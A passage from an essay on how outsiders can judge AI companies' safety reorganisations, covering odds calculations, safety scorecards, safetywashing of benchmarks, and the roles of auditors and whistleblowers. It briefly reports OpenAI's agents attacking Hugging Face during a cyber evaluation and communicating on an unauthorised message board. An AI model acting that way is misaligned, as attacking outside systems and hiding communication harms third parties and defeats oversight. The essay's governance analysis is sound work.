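The announcement multiplies the odds by 0.89 and the veto multiplies them by 6. Odds of 5.33 to 1 are a probability of about 84%.

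This calculation assumes that vetoes are equally common with and without a reassuring announcement, both among the good reorganisations and among the bad ones. That may well be false, because a company managing its image might publish the announcement and also arrange a veto of a model it was going to delay anyway. If that made vetoes 15% likely among the bad reorganisations with announcements, the final figure would be 64%.

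The other guesses matter as well. Each row of the table changes one of them and leaves the rest alone.

| Change to the example | Chance that the reorganisation serves safety |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| The outsider starts at 20% instead of 50% | 57% |
| The outsider starts at 80% | 96% |
| The announcement is 90% likely either way | 86% |
| A veto is only 10% likely if the reorganisation serves safety | 64% |
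| A veto is 30% likely either way | 47% |
| The committee vetoes nothing that year | 40% |

The announcement barely changes the result, whatever exact numbers we assign to it. The result depends mostly on the starting estimate and on how rarely a committee vetoes anything when the reorganisation doesn't serve safety, and that veto rate is hard for an outsider to know. A year without a veto is weak evidence, because in this example even a good committee usually goes a year without one.

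Counting the same kind of evidence twice can produce false confidence. Kolter testified that OpenAI's safety committee had formally requested two delays. An outsider who treated these as two independent vetoes would multiply the odds by 36 and get 97%. But the same committee made both requests, so the second adds much less than the first.

Such figures are not measurements, but the exercise is useful because it makes people ask how likely they would be to see the same evidence if the company's claim were false.

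### What the scorecards measure

Several groups have tried to grade AI companies more systematically. A scorecard can measure disclosure (what a company publishes), conduct (what it does) or outcomes (whether anyone is harmed), and a company can do well on one and badly on another.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight promises companies made from 2023 onwards into yes-or-no questions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated 12 developers' policies on behalf of SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathers evidence for its twice-yearly index and asks outside experts to grade it.

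| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 30 questions taken from the wording of the promises | 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power | 37 indicators in six areas, with no fixed weights |
| Evidence | Companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 | The text of each safety framework | Public sources up to 3 June 2026, and a survey that five of nine companies answered |
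| Scorers | Two of the researchers, working separately, then the whole team where they disagreed | Two researchers, each covering different criteria, with two more checking | Seven outside experts, each grading the areas they know |
| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Lowest | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F |
| Mainly measures | Disclosure | Disclosure, in the form of written commitments | Disclosure, with some conduct and outcomes |

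The choice of criteria explains much of the gap between 83% and 34%. Wang and colleagues gave a point for any adequate published step towards a promise, even if the company acted differently elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies also got full marks for labelling generated audio and images if they didn't produce any. Stelling and colleagues set a much higher standard, which they describe as aspirational, and marked companies down for phrases such as "may consider".

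An outsider judging a reorganisation can learn more from a company's scores on individual questions than from its total score. OpenAI had the highest total score on the White House promises, yet it failed the question about whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, which only Google and Inflection passed. Passing required public evidence that a named team had enough resources or the authority to deal with risks, which is close to what an outsider needs to know after a company has merged or closed a team.

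Careful scorers also disagree. The two researchers who scored companies' promises to the White House gave the same answer in 75.6% of 480 cases before discussing their disagreements. Their paper gives the average score for protecting models from theft as 17% in one place and about 23% in another. The difference comes from Palantir, which they list among the companies with no points but give full marks in their detailed results.

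Rankings also depend on which evidence is counted. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just above Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%. Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, because it also counted other evidence, such as published safety research. Meta's written policy was more explicit, but that doesn't mean Meta did more safety work.

Comparing grades from different years can also mislead. Between the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the summer edition, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The summer report urged it to reverse the change, yet raised its grade for safety frameworks from C+ to B-. Both are possible because Anthropic's new policy also provides for outside review of some of its reports, and reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. But someone comparing only the grades would not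 have known that Anthropic had dropped the promise. OpenAI's overall grade, meanwhile, fell from C+ to C on a change of only 0.03 points.

Good grades in the index are also limited evidence about outcomes. In the summer edition, OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broad range of tests and worked with outside testers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the grades on 7 July. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations the same day, after the server crash. Days later, its agents attacked Hugging Face during such an evaluation. The reviewers may have been right that OpenAI tested for more dangers than its competitors did, but they could not inspect the environment where it ran the tests. With only nine companies and few disclosed incidents, nobody can yet properly check whether higher grades predict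 fewer accidents.

### Do better benchmark scores mean safer models?

Companies may also defend a reorganisation by citing research results, especially scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of how models behave. A model may score higher on these tests simply because it is more capable in general, although the scores look more objective than a reviewer's grade.

*Safetywashing* (2024) found this pattern in many safety benchmarks and offers a way to check for it. For each of dozens of models, the researchers combined results on general tests of abilities such as knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score. They then calculated how closely the results on each safety benchmark followed that score. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, followed it closely. Results on many benchmarks also followed the amount of computing power used in training.

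An outsider can apply the same idea to a single claim. Suppose a company moves its safety researchers into product teams and then reports that its new model scores 85 on a safety test, up from 70 for the old one. If other companies' models of similar general ability also score about 85, the improvement probably came with greater general ability and isn't evidence that the reorganisation helped. If those models score about 72, the company's researchers have probably done something that others haven't, though they may have done it before the reorganisation.

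The method has limits. A model that makes fewer mistakes about drug doses is safer for patients, even if the improvement came entirely from general ability. A benchmark that is unrelated to general ability also doesn't necessarily measure safety. For example, a test of whether a model avoids the letter "e" might be unrelated to both general ability and safety. The correlations can also change as models improve, so figures from 2024 may not hold for the models of 2026.

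Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models in *Measuring What Matters* (2025) and found that many did not clearly define the quality they were supposed to measure. Few of the studies used statistical tests to compare models, so some reported differences could be due to chance. A two-point rise in a company's safety score may therefore not show that its models have become safer.

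Both criticisms are relevant to the Future of Life Institute's index, where four of the nine indicators for current harms are benchmarks or sets of benchmarks. One of the index's reviewers called this area "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and the institute advises readers to treat the benchmark results as a floor.

### Common mistakes

Much of the evidence is private, so a low score isn't proof of bad practice, though outsiders often read it that way. They can also make the opposite mistake and trust a detailed policy. xAI promised in its safety framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on its testing, according to Stelling and colleagues. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. OpenAI's agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message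 board since 12 May 2026, three weeks before the evidence deadline for the institute's index, but the reviewers could hardly have known.

Assessors also have interests. The Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026. Its index gives companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a statement, organised by the institute, against building superintelligence. One of the index's seven reviewers runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and another member of Encode signed Not For Private Gain's November 2025 statement on OpenAI. SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 to write its safety framework, then ranked the company third of 12. SaferAI disclosed this and published the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so a sceptic can redo the scoring. Doing so is a better response to a conflict of interest than ignoring the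 ratings, because people with no interest in AI safety seldom read hundreds of pages of company policy.

These connections also limit how far one assessment confirms another. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess safety frameworks, so an outsider shouldn't count a company's poor results in both organisations' assessments as two independent findings.

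Companies can also raise their scores without changing what they do. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a developer that copied its peers' best provision on each point would score 51%, almost three times the median of 18%. They reasonably see this as proof that better policies are feasible, but a company could reach 51% by redrafting its policy, without running any more tests. The scores will be more useful if outsiders also verify a sample of the promises, for example by checking whether the company published the test results it said it would.

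A company can also avoid an unfavourable comparison with its safety framework by editing the framework. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds and that Grok 4 exceeded them on cyber evaluations. xAI released the model in July 2025 and published the final framework a month later, without the thresholds. Someone who read only the final version would not know that the draft had included them.

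Some team closures are routine or even helpful, but many critics read every one as a retreat from safety. The *OpenAI Report Card*, for example, took its disputed count of four dissolved safety teams from a careers blog. Suppose a company is 60% likely to close a particular team if its reorganisation doesn't serve safety and 40% likely if it does. An outsider who thought the reorganisation was 50% likely to serve safety should lower that estimate to 40% after learning of the closure, which is a reason to look further but not to reach a verdict.

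What happened to the work matters much more than whether the safety team kept its name. If the researchers kept their computing power and their right to delay a release, closing the team may have changed little. If half of them left and the rest now need a product manager's permission to run a test, the company has weakened its safety work even if the team still exists on paper. The same questions apply when a company announces a new safety team, though critics and journalists tend to examine those announcements less closely.

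### What auditors and whistleblowers can add

An auditor with full access could settle many of these questions by comparing, say, ten model releases from the year before a reorganisation with ten from the year after. For each release, the auditor could check emails and minutes to see who saw the test results, how long they had to consider them, whether anybody objected, and what happened next. If safety staff delayed four releases before the change and none after it, the company would have to explain why. Outside testers who examine a model for dangerous abilities usually can't see whether an executive overruled a colleague.

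Stelling and colleagues argue that such audits can hold a company accountable even if it makes few firm promises in public, because the auditor checks what it does. Seven of the 12 frameworks they read earned no points for internal audit. They also warn that a company could commit to an outside audit but choose an auditor without the expertise or independence to do it well, which their scoring would not detect. The Future of Life Institute now asks companies whether their outside evaluators have financial or governance ties to them or depend on them commercially. Illinois's law on outside audits should produce more evidence, though the contract can limit the questions any auditor examines. For example, a company that weakened its safety policy a month earlier may still pass an audit of whether it followed that policy.

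Whistleblowers can raise matters that an auditor's contract doesn't cover. The public learned from anonymous insiders, not from an audit or a scorecard, that OpenAI's Superalignment team had received far less computing power than the company had promised. But an insider may see only one part of a company, and some have grievances. Their accounts deserve more weight when insiders from different teams agree on the facts or provide documents.

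Warnings from insiders also deserve more weight if the insiders stand to lose something by speaking out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, although he expected to lose his equity. His refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, just as a company's decision to give up something valuable is better evidence than an announcement. It doesn't show that he was right about the risks.

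If no insider complains about a reorganisation, outsiders should ask whether anyone could have done so safely. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. California's SB 53 now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, so silence may become more informative there. Where staff could still lose their jobs or shares for criticising a reorganisation, their silence is little evidence that it serves safety. Outsiders can also check whether the reorganisation changed who receives complaints, because employees are unlikely to report a manager's decision to that manager.
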